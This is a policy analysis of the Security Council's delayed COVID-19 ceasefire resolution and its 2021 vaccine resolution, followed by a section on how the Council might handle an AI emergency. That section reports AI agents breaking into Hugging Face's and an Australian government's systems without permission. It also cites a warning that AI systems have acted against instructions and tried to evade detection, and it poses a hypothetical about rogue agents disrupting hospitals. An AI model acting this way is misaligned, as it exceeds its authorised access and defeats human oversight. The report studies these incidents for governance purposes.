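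Wise and colleagues write that the resolution "did initially reinject momentum" into the ceasefire effort. They may mean diplomatic energy and public attention, because there is no sign of renewed momentum in the list of ceasefires. But the list could be incomplete. After the first news reports, they had difficulty verifying whether ceasefires were extended or broke down, including a four-month ceasefire that Myanmar's military declared in May. They could therefore have missed an extension that cited the pandemic or the resolution.

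Figures on deaths in those weeks don't reliably show whether fighting eased. *Global ceasefire*, an online encyclopaedia article, says more than 21,000 people died in conflict zones between the resolution and 24 September. That is about 250 a day, compared with a daily average of about 330 for the whole year in ACLED's data. But the two figures may cover different places, and the year's average includes the heavy fighting of the autumn.

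On 27 September, with one day of the requested pause left, Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders with a mostly Armenian population. The war killed about 6,700 people, which accounts for nearly all of Europe's increase in the table above. The two governments declared a truce on 10 October and renewed it on 17 and 25 October, but the fighting continued. After Azerbaijan had won on the battlefield, Russia brokered a ceasefire on 9 November that ended the war.

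This war counts particularly against the resolution because both parties were UN member states, which have far more reason to care about the Council's opinion than most rebel groups do. Mehrl and Thurner had also found fewer battles in the Caucasus in the spring, so that decline did not last.

The most promising ceasefire of the autumn was in Libya, where the two main sides signed a nationwide agreement on 23 October. Davis classifies it as unrelated to the appeal or the pandemic. Like the agreements in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, it came from negotiations over one particular war. This fits Crisis Group's April 2020 warning that a universal appeal could not remove the local motives for fighting.

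By October, Global Observatory's *COVID Check-up* (2020) found that even where armed parties had voiced support for the global ceasefire, this had not reduced violence. The resolution may still have helped in small ways. For example, a mediator may have used it to win a few quiet days for an aid convoy, which the tracker's list of declarations would probably not include. Researchers measured announcements, battles and deaths much more closely than whether medicine got through, although getting aid through was the stated purpose of the pause.

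### Would an earlier resolution have helped?

Several observers thought the Council had wasted an opportunity. Gowan told Rater that a resolution in April or May "could have made a significant difference", and called the July text a "belated face-saving device". Oxfam said the delay meant the UN had "failed to protect" millions of people. USIP said more cautiously that timely action "might have made a difference", because concern about the virus peaked in the early weeks.

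The mechanism behind these claims is plausible. Some fighters had already stopped in April, and persuading a group to extend a truce is easier than persuading it to begin one. Clayton and colleagues' idea of political cover suggests that a unanimous Council could have given hesitant leaders a better excuse to stop fighting than Guterres could alone. After the American objection of 8 May, PRIO complained that the UN could offer no significant support to preserve the short lulls that had emerged.

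How much difference an earlier vote could have made depends on when it was held. This table shows when some of the ceasefires linked to the appeal or the virus were due to end, according to Davis. Several parties broke their ceasefires before those dates.

| Party | Declared | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| Philippine government | 18 March | 15 April |
| Philippine communist rebels | 24 March | 30 April, after an extension |
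| ELN, Colombia | 29 March | 30 April |
| Main separatist group, Thailand | 3 April | 30 April |
| Saudi-led coalition, Yemen | 8 April | 21 May, after an extension |
| Rebel alliance, Myanmar | 1 April | 30 May, after an extension |
| Military, Myanmar | 9 May | 31 August |

Before the United States and China's dispute over the WHO delayed the resolution, diplomats expected a vote around 30 April, when the ceasefires in Colombia and Thailand and the rebels' ceasefire in the Philippines were all due to end. Even without that dispute, the resolution would have come at the last minute for those three. To give them real support, the Council would have had to act in the first half of April, while its members were still arguing about the virus's origin, sanctions and counter-terrorism. Crisis Group's June assessment puts the missed chance in late March or early April, which is therefore more convincing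 than May.

A vote in early May could still have come in time to affect the truces in Yemen and Myanmar. It seems more likely to have helped in Yemen, because the United States had influence over Saudi Arabia and the UN already had a peace plan to offer. But the Houthis wanted an end to the blockade, which a general text about the pandemic would not have given them. In Myanmar, the military had excluded Rakhine State, where the fighting was heaviest, from its ceasefire.

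In Colombia, the Council could have urged the government to talk to the ELN, but the final resolution contained nothing that specific. In the Philippines, the two sides needed a hotline or a neutral monitor more than another appeal, and the resolution provided neither.

The strongest evidence against a large effect is that warring parties in 31 of ACLED's 43 countries did nothing in response to Guterres's appeal in the seven weeks after it. The Council's record in Syria suggests that they would not have listened to the Council either, since its unanimous demand for a 30-day pause in 2018 did not stop the assault on Eastern Ghouta. Libya's parties also went back to fighting almost at once in March 2020, when hope for a pandemic truce was at its highest.

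An early resolution also might not have changed minds on its own. The Council could have agreed in the first days of April only if its permanent members had been cooperating, and much of the benefit would then have come from their joint pressure on allies rather than from the text. If the five governments had passed the same resolution in April while still blaming each other for the virus, it would probably have achieved much less. Russian aircraft were bombing north-western Syria again in late June, only days before Russia voted for the ceasefire.

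People were harmed during the delay, but that doesn't show the delay caused the harm. The Norwegian Refugee Council reported on 22 May that armed conflict had displaced 660,000 people since the appeal, according to the title of a report listed in Control Arms' *Arms Control in the Time of COVID-19*. Supporting Oxfam's charge would require evidence that a resolution could have protected many such people. Researchers could identify hardly anyone the July resolution protected. That finding is imperfect evidence about April, because by July fear of the virus had faded and most of the spring truces had ended.

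The evidence supports little more than USIP's "might have made a difference", and Gowan's "significant difference" is probably too strong. The most likely gain from a vote in early April was a few more weeks of quiet in one or two wars. Colombia was the best candidate because the ELN had stopped attacking. A few quieter weeks would have mattered a lot to people living near the fighting, but would barely have changed the global total of 120,871 deaths.

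## What did the rest of the UN do meanwhile, and what did the Council do next?

Most of the UN's work on the pandemic went ahead before the Security Council acted. The General Assembly passed two resolutions in April 2020, and by then aid agencies, envoys and peacekeepers were already changing their plans. After adopting resolution 2532 in July, the Council met several times to discuss the results. In February 2021 it passed a second resolution, on vaccines, just eight days after members first saw a draft.

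### The Assembly's first resolution

On 27 March, the day the Council agreed how to vote by letter, the Assembly authorised its president to circulate drafts under a silence procedure of at least 72 hours. The UN General Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly during the coronavirus disease* (2020) required him to first consult the General Committee, which organises the Assembly's work.

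The Assembly adopted resolution 74/270 this way on 2 April, ten days after Guterres's appeal. Ghana, Indonesia, Liechtenstein, Norway, Singapore and Switzerland had proposed it. The Assembly called for closer international cooperation, asked Guterres to lead a global response and rejected racism and xenophobia. The resolution contained no specific measures, and its sponsors said they expected other resolutions to supply them.

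A Russian draft failed the same day. It too called for solidarity, but also for an end to trade wars and to sanctions imposed without the Council's approval. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Ukraine objected, according to The Day's *UN adopts resolution urging global cooperation on COVID-19*. The Assembly's president gave members until 7 April to settle their differences, then concluded that more time wouldn't help and ended the procedure, according to his letter (UN General Assembly, 2020). Members objected to a revised Russian draft and a Saudi one later in April.

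Each of the Assembly's 193 members could in effect veto a text, compared with five members of the Council. The Assembly was therefore quick only when no government objected strongly enough to block a text.

### Mexico refuses to remove the WHO

The Assembly's second resolution, 74/274, ran into the same American objection that later held up the Council. Pablo Arrocha Olabuenaga, who coordinated legal affairs at Mexico's UN mission, recalls in *A Light in the Darkness* (2021) that Mexico sent its first draft to all members on 3 April. The draft dealt with fair access to medicines, vaccines and equipment, and its first paragraph acknowledged the WHO's "crucial leading role", a phrase nobody asked Mexico to remove.

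The draft entered the silence procedure on 15 April, the day after Trump halted American funding of the WHO. American diplomats told the Mexicans that they had instructions from Washington to object.

Mexico would not change the text, but suggested that the United States let the resolution pass and distance itself from the paragraph in a formal statement. The Americans said this wasn't enough and kept threatening to object until the last minute. Mexico kept collecting co-sponsors to make objecting politically harder, and ended up with 179. No country had objected when the deadline passed at 5 p.m. on 20 April. The United States then dissociated itself from the paragraph on the WHO and from another on a possible UN task force, according to Just Security's *Mexico's Initiative to Ensure Global Access to Medicines, Vaccines and Medical Equipment*, which also gives the Mexican side.

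Eighteen days later the United States broke silence in the Council over a much weaker phrase. It could have accepted the text and recorded its disagreement, as it had with Mexico's.

Mexico's success strengthens the case for having called a vote in May, though not conclusively. The United States may have cared less about what the Assembly said, since the Council's resolutions carry more weight. The account also comes from Mexican diplomats, who had reason to stress their own firmness. Even so, the United States evidently could drop its objection when a sponsor held out and most countries had signed on.

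### What the Assembly could not do

In resolution 74/274 the Assembly asked Guterres to recommend ways of expanding production and getting supplies to everyone who needed them. It also called on governments to prevent "undue stockpiling", but they had no legal duty to comply. In February 2021 Mexico's foreign minister told the Council that ten countries had administered three-quarters of the first vaccine doses, and that more than 100 countries had administered none or only a token number.

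Neither April resolution dealt with the wars. In June, 170 or 171 states and observers (published counts differ) signed a separate statement backing the ceasefire appeal. By January 2021, France counted more than 180 countries in support of the appeal. So Guterres never lacked declared support from governments, and the Council's endorsement could add little to the number, but it could add the agreement of the five permanent members.

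The Assembly was also slow when it tried to do more. Members began negotiating a broad resolution on the pandemic in May and adopted it on 11 September, so it took longer than resolution 2532. By then they could vote normally again. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Omnibus Resolution Calling for Holistic COVID-19 Response* gives the result as 169 in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against, and either could have blocked the resolution alone had the silence procedure still applied. The text recognised the WHO's leadership, but *UN Assembly Approves Pandemic Resolution; US, Israel Object* (Lederer, 2020) reports that they were protesting over a late Cuban amendment against unilateral sanctions.

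### Aid, peacekeepers and envoys

In March, Guterres launched a humanitarian plan for the pandemic. By September the UN was seeking $10 billion to help 250 million people in 63 countries, and donors had given about $2.4 billion. Abarry's *Letter dated 11 September 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020) reproduces UN officials' briefings to the Council on the results. Aid organisations had given protective equipment to 730,000 health workers. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, had run flights to replace commercial ones that had stopped, and had moved 21,000 health and aid workers to and from the places that needed them.

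The United States told the same meeting that it had supplied $908 million of this money by mid-August, or 44 per cent of the total. That made it the largest single funder of the UN's humanitarian response, even while it was holding up the Council's resolution over a mention of one UN agency.

Peacekeeping missions also responded early. In April Guterres set them four aims: to support host governments, protect UN staff, slow the spread of the virus while helping vulnerable communities, and carry on with their mandates. In paragraph 6 of resolution 2532, three months later, the Council mostly told them to do what they were already doing. By 9 September the missions, which had more than 100,000 personnel, had recorded 1,049 cases and 18 deaths, but their precautions had also reduced patrols and contact with local people.

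Guterres's envoys moved much of their diplomacy online. In Libya they brought the two sides' military officers together by video, and in Yemen they consulted more than 500 people about what peace would require. Talks on Sudan moved online in April and produced an agreement between the transitional authorities and several armed groups at the end of August. Syrian delegates met in person in Geneva in August but had to pause when four of them tested positive.

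These efforts ran into obstacles that a stronger Council might have eased. Mark Lowcock, the UN's humanitarian chief, said visa restrictions were holding up more than 1,000 international aid staff. Resolution 2532, unlike the 2014 Ebola resolution, did not ask governments to ease travel restrictions.

### The Council reviews its resolution

The British representative said the meeting on 9 September 2020 was the Council's first on carrying out the resolution. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, reported that many of the spring truces had expired, with "little improvement on the ground". She had expected the pandemic to change the course of wars, but in several it had not. Belgium conceded that the call for a ceasefire "did not have the effect we hoped for".

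China and the United States used the occasion to resume their quarrel. China described resolution 2532 as a strong message of support for the WHO, although the text does not name the organization. The American representative accused the Chinese Communist Party of hiding the truth about the outbreak, and accused the WHO of depending on the party.

The Council met again on 25 January 2021. The United Nations' *Risk of Instability, Tension Growing, amid Glaring Inequalities in Global COVID-19 Recovery* records that this time DiCarlo credited Guterres's appeal with giving "new momentum" to some peace processes, and pointed to the ceasefires in Libya and Ukraine. Crediting the appeal was generous, since both ceasefires came from separate negotiations. The evidence better supports Norway's representative, who said that most of the announced ceasefires had been one-sided and limited, with nobody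 to coordinate or monitor them.

Russia told the same meeting that resolution 2532 supported lifting unilateral sanctions, even though the United States had obtained a weaker verb in June 2020.

The most important news came from the American representative, who reported that Joe Biden had signed a letter on 20 January, his first day as president, retracting the US withdrawal from the WHO.

### A vaccine resolution in eight days

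The United Kingdom held the Council's presidency in February 2021 and led the drafting of the new text. It announced its plan on 17 February, circulated a draft on the 18th and held one round of expert talks on the 22nd, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). The Council unanimously adopted the text as resolution 2565 on 26 February, and all fifteen members co-sponsored it.

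| | Resolution 2532 (July 2020) | Resolution 2565 (February 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| From first draft shown to all members to adoption | 69 days | 8 days |
| The WHO | No mention | Several mentions, with praise for its "key leadership role" |
| Transparency | No mention | Appears in a passage on a WHO call to share data |
| Humanitarian pause | "Calls upon" parties to pause for at least 90 days | "Demands" a pause, with no set length |
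| Reports to the Council | Updates, with no dates | Reports "frequently and as necessary", with recommendations |
| Parties that keep fighting | Nothing | The Council intends to review cases that block vaccination and consider further measures |

The full text is in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 26 February 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021). The text also mentions COVAX, a scheme co-led by the WHO that bought vaccines in bulk and shared them among countries. In one paragraph of the preamble, the Council endorsed both transparency and the "crucial role of the WHO", which China and the United States, respectively, had spent the spring of 2020 keeping out of a resolution. The Council also expressed concern that its earlier ceasefire call "was not fully heeded".

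Diplomats gave much of the credit to the new American government. Crisis Group's *A Fresh Chance for the Security Council to Tackle COVID-19* (2021) describes a "Biden effect", in which American negotiators worked on technical details rather than contesting the WHO's role. The new text praised the WHO more warmly than any draft under discussion in May 2020, and the United States voted for it. The 61 days saved are also close to the roughly two months of delay caused by the WHO dispute, though both figures are rough and the match may be a coincidence.

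The drafters could also copy the ceasefire demand and the counter-terrorism exemption from resolution 2532, so they didn't have to negotiate either from scratch. Vaccination gave them a narrower, more practical subject. South Africa, which had pressed for sanctions waivers, had left the Council. Sanctions came up again when Russia asked to restore the sentence recognising Guterres's "efforts and measures". The United States and the European members objected strongly, then gave way.

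Only China seriously questioned the timing. From 24 February it repeatedly asked for more time, because it was uneasy about the pace and wanted instructions on late changes. It eventually voted for the text, although a phrase it had asked for was not included. The change of government in Washington is probably the main reason nobody fought over the WHO, but an experienced penholder with a ready-made model would have saved some time anyway.

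Crisis Group found that nearly six weeks after quickly agreeing on Resolution 2565, the Council had done little to follow up, mainly because there weren't enough vaccines. The Council didn't hold its first session on carrying out the resolution until July, according to Security Council Report's *Consultations on Resolution 2565 on the Equitable Distribution of the COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021). COVAX fell far short of its goals that year, as the United Nations later acknowledged, and the demand for vaccination truces was of little use to countries that had no vaccine to deliver.

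### The United States leaves the WHO again

Biden's reversal lasted four years. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed an executive order, *Withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization*, that revoked Biden's letter and repeated his own main complaints from 2020. Withdrawal requires a year's notice, and on 22 January 2026 the American government announced that it had left.

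The obstacle of 2020 has therefore returned, at least for resolutions on health. In a new pandemic, the United States would have the same reasons to refuse praise for the WHO. It might be more flexible now that it has left the organization, since it accepted an indirect reference in June 2020, soon after Trump had announced the first exit. Drafters could reuse that wording, but they would have to persuade China to settle for it again.

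### How much depended on the Council?

Very little of the health and aid response depended on the Council. The WHO declared the emergency in January 2020 without asking the Council, and donors paid for aid without a resolution. The worst shortfalls were in things the Council did not control. In September 2020 Lowcock complained that only 7 per cent of the $143 billion in crisis financing from international lenders had gone to low-income countries. Several Council members were among the lenders' largest shareholders, but they could have changed this through the lenders' own boards rather than through the Council.

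Even truces for vaccination did not need a Council resolution. UN agencies have arranged "days of tranquility" in wars since the 1980s, and in Sudan in 2005 they used three such days to vaccinate more than 5 million children against polio. Crisis Group notes that most studies find such pauses work best when people on the ground negotiate the terms and the fighters see some benefit.

The Council mattered more to the peacekeeping missions it had created, which need its mandates to operate. The ceasefire was the other part of the response where it could offer something distinctive. DiCarlo told members in September that support from states "with leverage" was essential to changing warring parties' calculations. The resolution did not commit any permanent member to using that leverage, and Guterres could not make them do so.

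## Would the Council be paralysed in the same way by a sudden AI emergency?

The Security Council would probably meet on a sudden AI emergency within days, whereas it first met on COVID-19 seventy days after the WHO declared an emergency. Agreeing on a text would be much harder if an American or Chinese AI system caused the harm, because the government concerned could veto any text that blamed it or required it to act. Agreement would be easier if neither government could be held responsible for the emergency.

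### What Council members have said about AI

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States held another in December 2024, and South Korea held one in September 2025 where countries outside the Council could also speak. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) lists two informal meetings in the same period, one on disinformation and hate speech and one on trustworthy AI. On 2 September 2026, members informally discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

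On 23 September France, which held the Council's presidency, convened a ministerial meeting on the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the risk that humans lose control of them.

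Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that "the dangers are real and imminent". Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, said AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. Sam Altman, head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, said that labs in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions alone (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

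According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio said that some leading companies' systems had already acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Amodei was most concerned about biological weapons and about AI improving faster than its developers could control it. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-source AI models, was less alarmed. He warned against stories that spread fear and thought the biggest risk was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while others did not.

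Amodei and Altman sell the technology they were warning about, so they have a stake in how governments regulate it. Bengio has no such stake, and his warning was at least as strong as theirs.

The governments were much further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told members, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices rather than set up "a global regulatory scheme". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. The French foreign minister wanted an international framework to regulate AI, and his British counterpart said that governments couldn't leave protecting the public to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News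 (2026).

These positions leave more room for agreement in an emergency than they first appear to. Kratsios objected to a lasting global scheme, which is different from a request to contain one incident. Fu supported emergency response, but China may still not want the Council to run it. In 2024, when Council members discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and suggested taking it to other forums.

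Russia has been the permanent member most doubtful about the Council taking up AI. Security Council Report notes that at the September 2025 meeting Russia questioned how AI as a general theme related to the Council's mandate. On cyberattacks, Russia has argued that the General Assembly should remain the main forum, and has warned that until the problem of identifying attackers is solved, Council debates may become an "exchange of unsubstantiated allegations".

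At a Council open debate on 24 November 2026 on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, Guterres told members they had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising the world. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. These proposals were close to what Kratsios had rejected two months earlier.

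Much of Guterres's speech concerned weapons, disinformation and the race between countries and companies. In 2023 he had called on governments to finish negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. The week before the November debate, about 100 countries meeting in Geneva failed even to start negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

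The Council does not appear to have adopted any text devoted to AI. By March 2026 its only separate text on technology was a presidential statement from October 2024, drafted by Switzerland, on scientific developments in general. Presidential statements need the agreement of all fifteen members but rank below resolutions. On 31 December 2025 Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security, but they spoke only for themselves. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, says the statement's careful wording reflected divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Accounts of the September and November 2026 meetings mention no agreed text.

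The Council also does not appear to have met specifically about that summer's incidents, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into computers without permission. In July OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and Delangue described the attack to the Council in September. On the day he spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files. Members could discuss such cases at France's meeting, but it came more than two months after the Hugging Face breach and covered frontier AI in general.

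### What carries over from 2020

Few published works seem to compare the Council's response to COVID-19 with an AI emergency. Security Council Report cites resolution 2532 and the 2014 Ebola resolution, but only as evidence that the Council has dealt with issues other than armed conflict. These precedents and Pobjie's argument about implied powers help to show that the Council could lawfully act on AI, but not that its members could agree to do so.

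The United States and China, which blocked each other's texts in 2020, would probably be involved in an AI emergency too, since they are the dominant developers of AI. Their roles might be reversed. The breaches at Hugging Face and in Australia both involved an American company's agents, so in a larger incident of that kind the United States would be in the position China was in over the virus.

If an American system caused the harm, China would have good reason to demand a statement of its origin and a call for transparency, as Washington did in 2020, and the United States would have good reason to refuse. If a Chinese system caused it, the two governments would be back in their 2020 positions. Each government's position on transparency would depend on whose system had failed, so its record in 2020 is of little use in predicting which side it would take in an AI crisis.

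Blame would also be harder to settle. Attackers can hide where an operation started or plant evidence that points to someone else. Security Council Report adds that even when investigators trace an attack to a particular computer, they may not learn who ordered it. An autonomous agent may have acted without any order. The developer and the user might blame each other, and both might say that somebody had stolen the system.

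The Council dealt with a smaller dispute of this kind in March 2020, the month of Guterres's ceasefire appeal. Georgia had written to the Council in February about a large cyberattack on its government, courts and media in October 2019. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised the attack in a closed session on 5 March, then told journalists that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia said nobody had produced any evidence, and the discussion led to no formal outcome.

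The proposals the Council heard in September 2026 could cause disputes like those over the WHO and transparency. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman wanted secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other. Amodei proposed common testing standards and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did.

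These are sensible ideas, but an emergency resolution that included any of them would have to specify who reports, to whom, and who judges the report. A sentence praising the UN's scientific panel could stall the resolution, as praise for the WHO did in April 2020, because the United States could see it as a step towards the global governance it opposes. A duty to share agent traces could be disputed as the transparency clause was, and it would also expose companies' commercial and security secrets.

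Amodei also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Narrow aims help but don't guarantee agreement. China, for example, rejected the short German and Estonian draft in May 2020.

### What is different about AI

No international body can declare a global AI emergency and recommend what governments should do about it, as the WHO can for disease. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, along with an annual dialogue on how to govern it. The panel can assess evidence, and it published an account of the Hugging Face breach as the Assembly's 2026 session opened. At the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN agency to help monitor and govern AI. Three years later he was still asking for a framework.

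A dispute over whether to mention the WHO held up resolution 2532 for about two months. Drafters couldn't have the same dispute in an AI emergency, because there is no equivalent agency to name. But the WHO had established that there was a pandemic before the dispute began, and no Council member contested that. In an AI emergency, the Council might first have to argue about whether separate failures in several countries were one event, and whether AI had caused them.

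Much of the evidence would belong to private companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council in 2023 that companies had an information advantage over governments because there were no agreed ways to test advanced systems. A government hit by an attack might need a foreign company's records to find out what had happened. The Council's decisions bind states, so it would normally have to ask a government to make the company hand over the records, and for an American company that would be the US government.

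The Council might therefore have to restrain a permanent member, whereas resolution 2532 mainly concerned wars fought by others. A country would lose much more from a resolution requiring it to shut down an AI system, or to let outsiders inspect it, than Trump would have lost from a reference to the WHO.

The law is probably not the main difficulty. The Charter covers threats to peace whatever technology they involve, and Article 41 allows the Council to order the interruption of "means of communication", which some lawyers think could include digital networks. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on it under Chapter VI, but members have rarely enforced that rule, and a government can try to avoid it by arguing that the matter is a "situation" and not a dispute. The rule doesn't apply to Chapter VII, so a permanent member could always veto a binding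 order.

One difference could make agreement faster. A government in a standoff like the one over the WHO has a reason to hold out for one more day as long as

$$p \times v > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the other side gives in that day, *v* is what the preferred wording is worth to the government, and *c* is what another day without a resolution costs it. In the spring of 2020 *c* was close to zero in Washington and Beijing, so even a small chance of winning justified waiting.

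If an AI system were shutting down power stations in both countries, *c* could be very large, and arguing over a phrase would look foolish. But if the harm fell entirely on other countries, a government that expected the resolution to blame it would gain from each day of delay. Its *c* would be negative, and it would have no reason to give in. So an AI emergency could produce either a faster agreement than in 2020 or none at all, depending on who was suffering and who looked responsible.

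### Agents of disputed origin

Suppose that on a Monday autonomous agents begin to disrupt electricity and hospital computers in five countries, none of them a permanent member. By Wednesday, investigators in two of the countries say the agents run on an American company's model. The US government replies that someone abroad stole and altered the model. China says the United States should explain what happened, and some American officials suggest that China stole it.

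The five countries ask for a Council meeting. An elected member circulates a draft in which the Council expresses concern, calls on all states to stop harmful agents operating from their territory, asks for information about the cause, and requests a report from the Secretary-General with advice from the scientific panel. Each of the main disputes of 2020 has a counterpart here.

| Dispute in 2020 | Counterpart in the AI emergency | Possible way round it |
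|---|---|---|
| Whether a pandemic was the Council's business | Whether an AI failure is | Refer to its effects on peace and security, and leave AI in general alone |
| The virus's name and origin | The name of the model, its developer and its country | Use a neutral name for the incident |
| Naming the WHO | Naming the UN's scientific panel | Mention the Assembly resolution that created it |
| Transparency about the outbreak | Sharing agent traces and company records | "Encourage" states to share relevant information |
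| The counter-terrorism exemption | An exemption for military and intelligence systems | Limit the text to the agents behind this incident |
| Sanctions waivers | Access to restricted AI tools for defence | Call for help to the affected countries without mentioning restrictions |

The Council would probably get past the first dispute quickly. A European diplomat told Reuters before the September 2026 meeting that the loss of control over AI fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*. Russia might object in principle, but it took part when the Council met in September 2024 on exploding communication devices in Lebanon, and recommended a UN directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. Failing hospitals in five countries are easier to connect with international security than AI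 as a general theme.

The origin of the AI agents would be a much bigger problem than the origin of the virus. Members eventually agreed to write "COVID-19" and leave out where the virus came from, because a ceasefire would help patients regardless. But whoever runs the agents may be able to switch them off, so a resolution that doesn't say who runs them may fail to ask the right government to act.

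The draft avoids this problem by addressing all states. A penholder could copy wording almost unchanged from the voluntary norms that governments have endorsed through the General Assembly. Under those norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and should respond when another country asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure.

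Even familiar wording does not guarantee agreement. In 2021 Estonia sounded out other Council members about a presidential statement on cybersecurity that recognised the progress made in the Assembly. Estonia gave up because the members disagreed over how international law applied and feared that the Council would interfere with the Assembly's talks. In 2024, negotiators removed a section on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI, from the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement among UN members. Governments had more time to agree on both occasions than they would in an emergency.

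Several permanent members are developing military AI, and *Aware but Unwired* expects them to resist Council regulation of it. They would want to be sure that a demand to stop "harmful agents" did not cover their own cyber operations. Exempting all military and intelligence systems could do real damage, because a government could describe almost anything as one of those, much as governments could describe attacks in Syria as counter-terrorism. Limiting the text to a single incident would be safer, but members would have to agree on which agents caused it.

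Access to defensive tools could also divide the Council. Delangue told the Council that his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The five countries might reasonably ask for unrestricted tools too. At the Council's December 2024 meeting, Fu said that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers" (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*). If China asked for the emergency text to oppose such barriers, the United States might suspect an attack on its wider technology policy, as it had suspected that sanctions waivers were about more than medicine.

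In this hypothetical, the five countries would probably get their meeting by the end of the week. A short statement of concern, with a general call for cooperation, might follow within a week or two. The Council would be very unlikely to order Washington to shut down the company's model or to let foreign investigators examine it, because the United States could veto the order. China would probably veto a text that accused it of theft.

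A vague statement would do little to restart a power station, but the meeting could still be useful. The United States could tell the affected governments there that it had not ordered the attack and would help to stop it. If they believed this, they would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an act of war and retaliate. In 2020 there was no comparable benefit for a rebel group that had already decided to keep fighting.

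### How quickly the facts came out in July 2026

The Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how fast the Council would have to work. It lasted three days, from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The next table shows when the Council would have responded if it had started on the day of the disclosure and moved at the pace of earlier cases.

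| Earlier response | Time it took | Same pace from 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency meetings on Lebanon (2024) and Poland (2025) | 2 days after the latest incident | 18 July |
| Vaccine resolution (2021) | 8 days from the first draft shown to all members | 24 July |
| Ebola resolution (2014) | 41 days from the WHO's declaration | 26 August |
| COVID-19 resolution (2020) | 100 days from the ceasefire appeal | 24 October |

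All of these dates come after the breach was over, so even the fastest response would have been too late to stop it. Pace alone therefore doesn't make the Council's record on COVID-19 relevant. Guterres told members in 2025 that AI-enabled attacks could disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure "in minutes", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Fifteen delegations that have to consult their capitals can't act in time to prevent such an attack. They can only deal with what follows, such as the search for the source, requests for help and the danger that somebody retaliates against the wrong country.

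For those purposes, meeting very early also has a drawback. On 18 July members would have been discussing an attack that OpenAI had not yet traced to its own agents. If the victims had been governments, each could have used the meeting to accuse its usual enemy. Russia's warning about unsubstantiated allegations has some merit here, even though it suits a country that others often accuse of cyberattacks. An early meeting should probably stick to the damage and the help that countries need, and leave blame until investigators have more evidence.

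The July 2026 incident is a weak guide to how the Council would handle another AI emergency. The victim was a company, and no government appears to have asked the Council to meet, so the incident didn't test how fast the Council could have acted. OpenAI also identified its own agents, which a hostile state would have no reason to do. The Council can't respond to an emergency that the affected government hasn't noticed or would prefer to keep quiet. In Australia, the breach happened in June, but the prime minister didn't disclose it until 23 September.

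### What if no permanent member is to blame?

The best reason to doubt that the Council would be as slow as it was in 2020 is that it acted faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after the WHO's Ebola declaration in 2014, when no Council member was blaming a permanent member. On this view, a quarrel between two governments caused the delay in 2020, so the delay is weak evidence of how the Council would handle other emergencies.

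This objection holds for some AI emergencies. For example, a criminal gang might use freely available software to attack hospitals in Europe, Asia and America at once. All five permanent members would then be victims or potential victims, and they could condemn the gang as easily as they condemned terrorists in 2001. They could also ask every country to arrest the gang's members and freeze its money, demands the Council already knows how to make.

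The Council's record on newer kinds of attack is less encouraging. It met quickly on Lebanon in 2024, and in 2021 it discussed a suspected Iranian drone attack on an oil tanker near Oman eight days after the attack. Neither discussion appears to have led to a resolution. The countries under suspicion, Israel and Iran, have no veto, but each has close relations with at least one government that does. The Council may therefore fail to act quickly when suspicion falls on a country close to a permanent member, as well as on a permanent member itself.

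The Council can meet quickly and still achieve little. In September 2025, Poland said that Russian drones had entered its airspace, and the Council met two days after the incursion. Russia could not veto the meeting, but it rejected the accusation as baseless. Journalists would probably report a meeting on an AI emergency as Council action, but a meeting requires far less agreement than a resolution.

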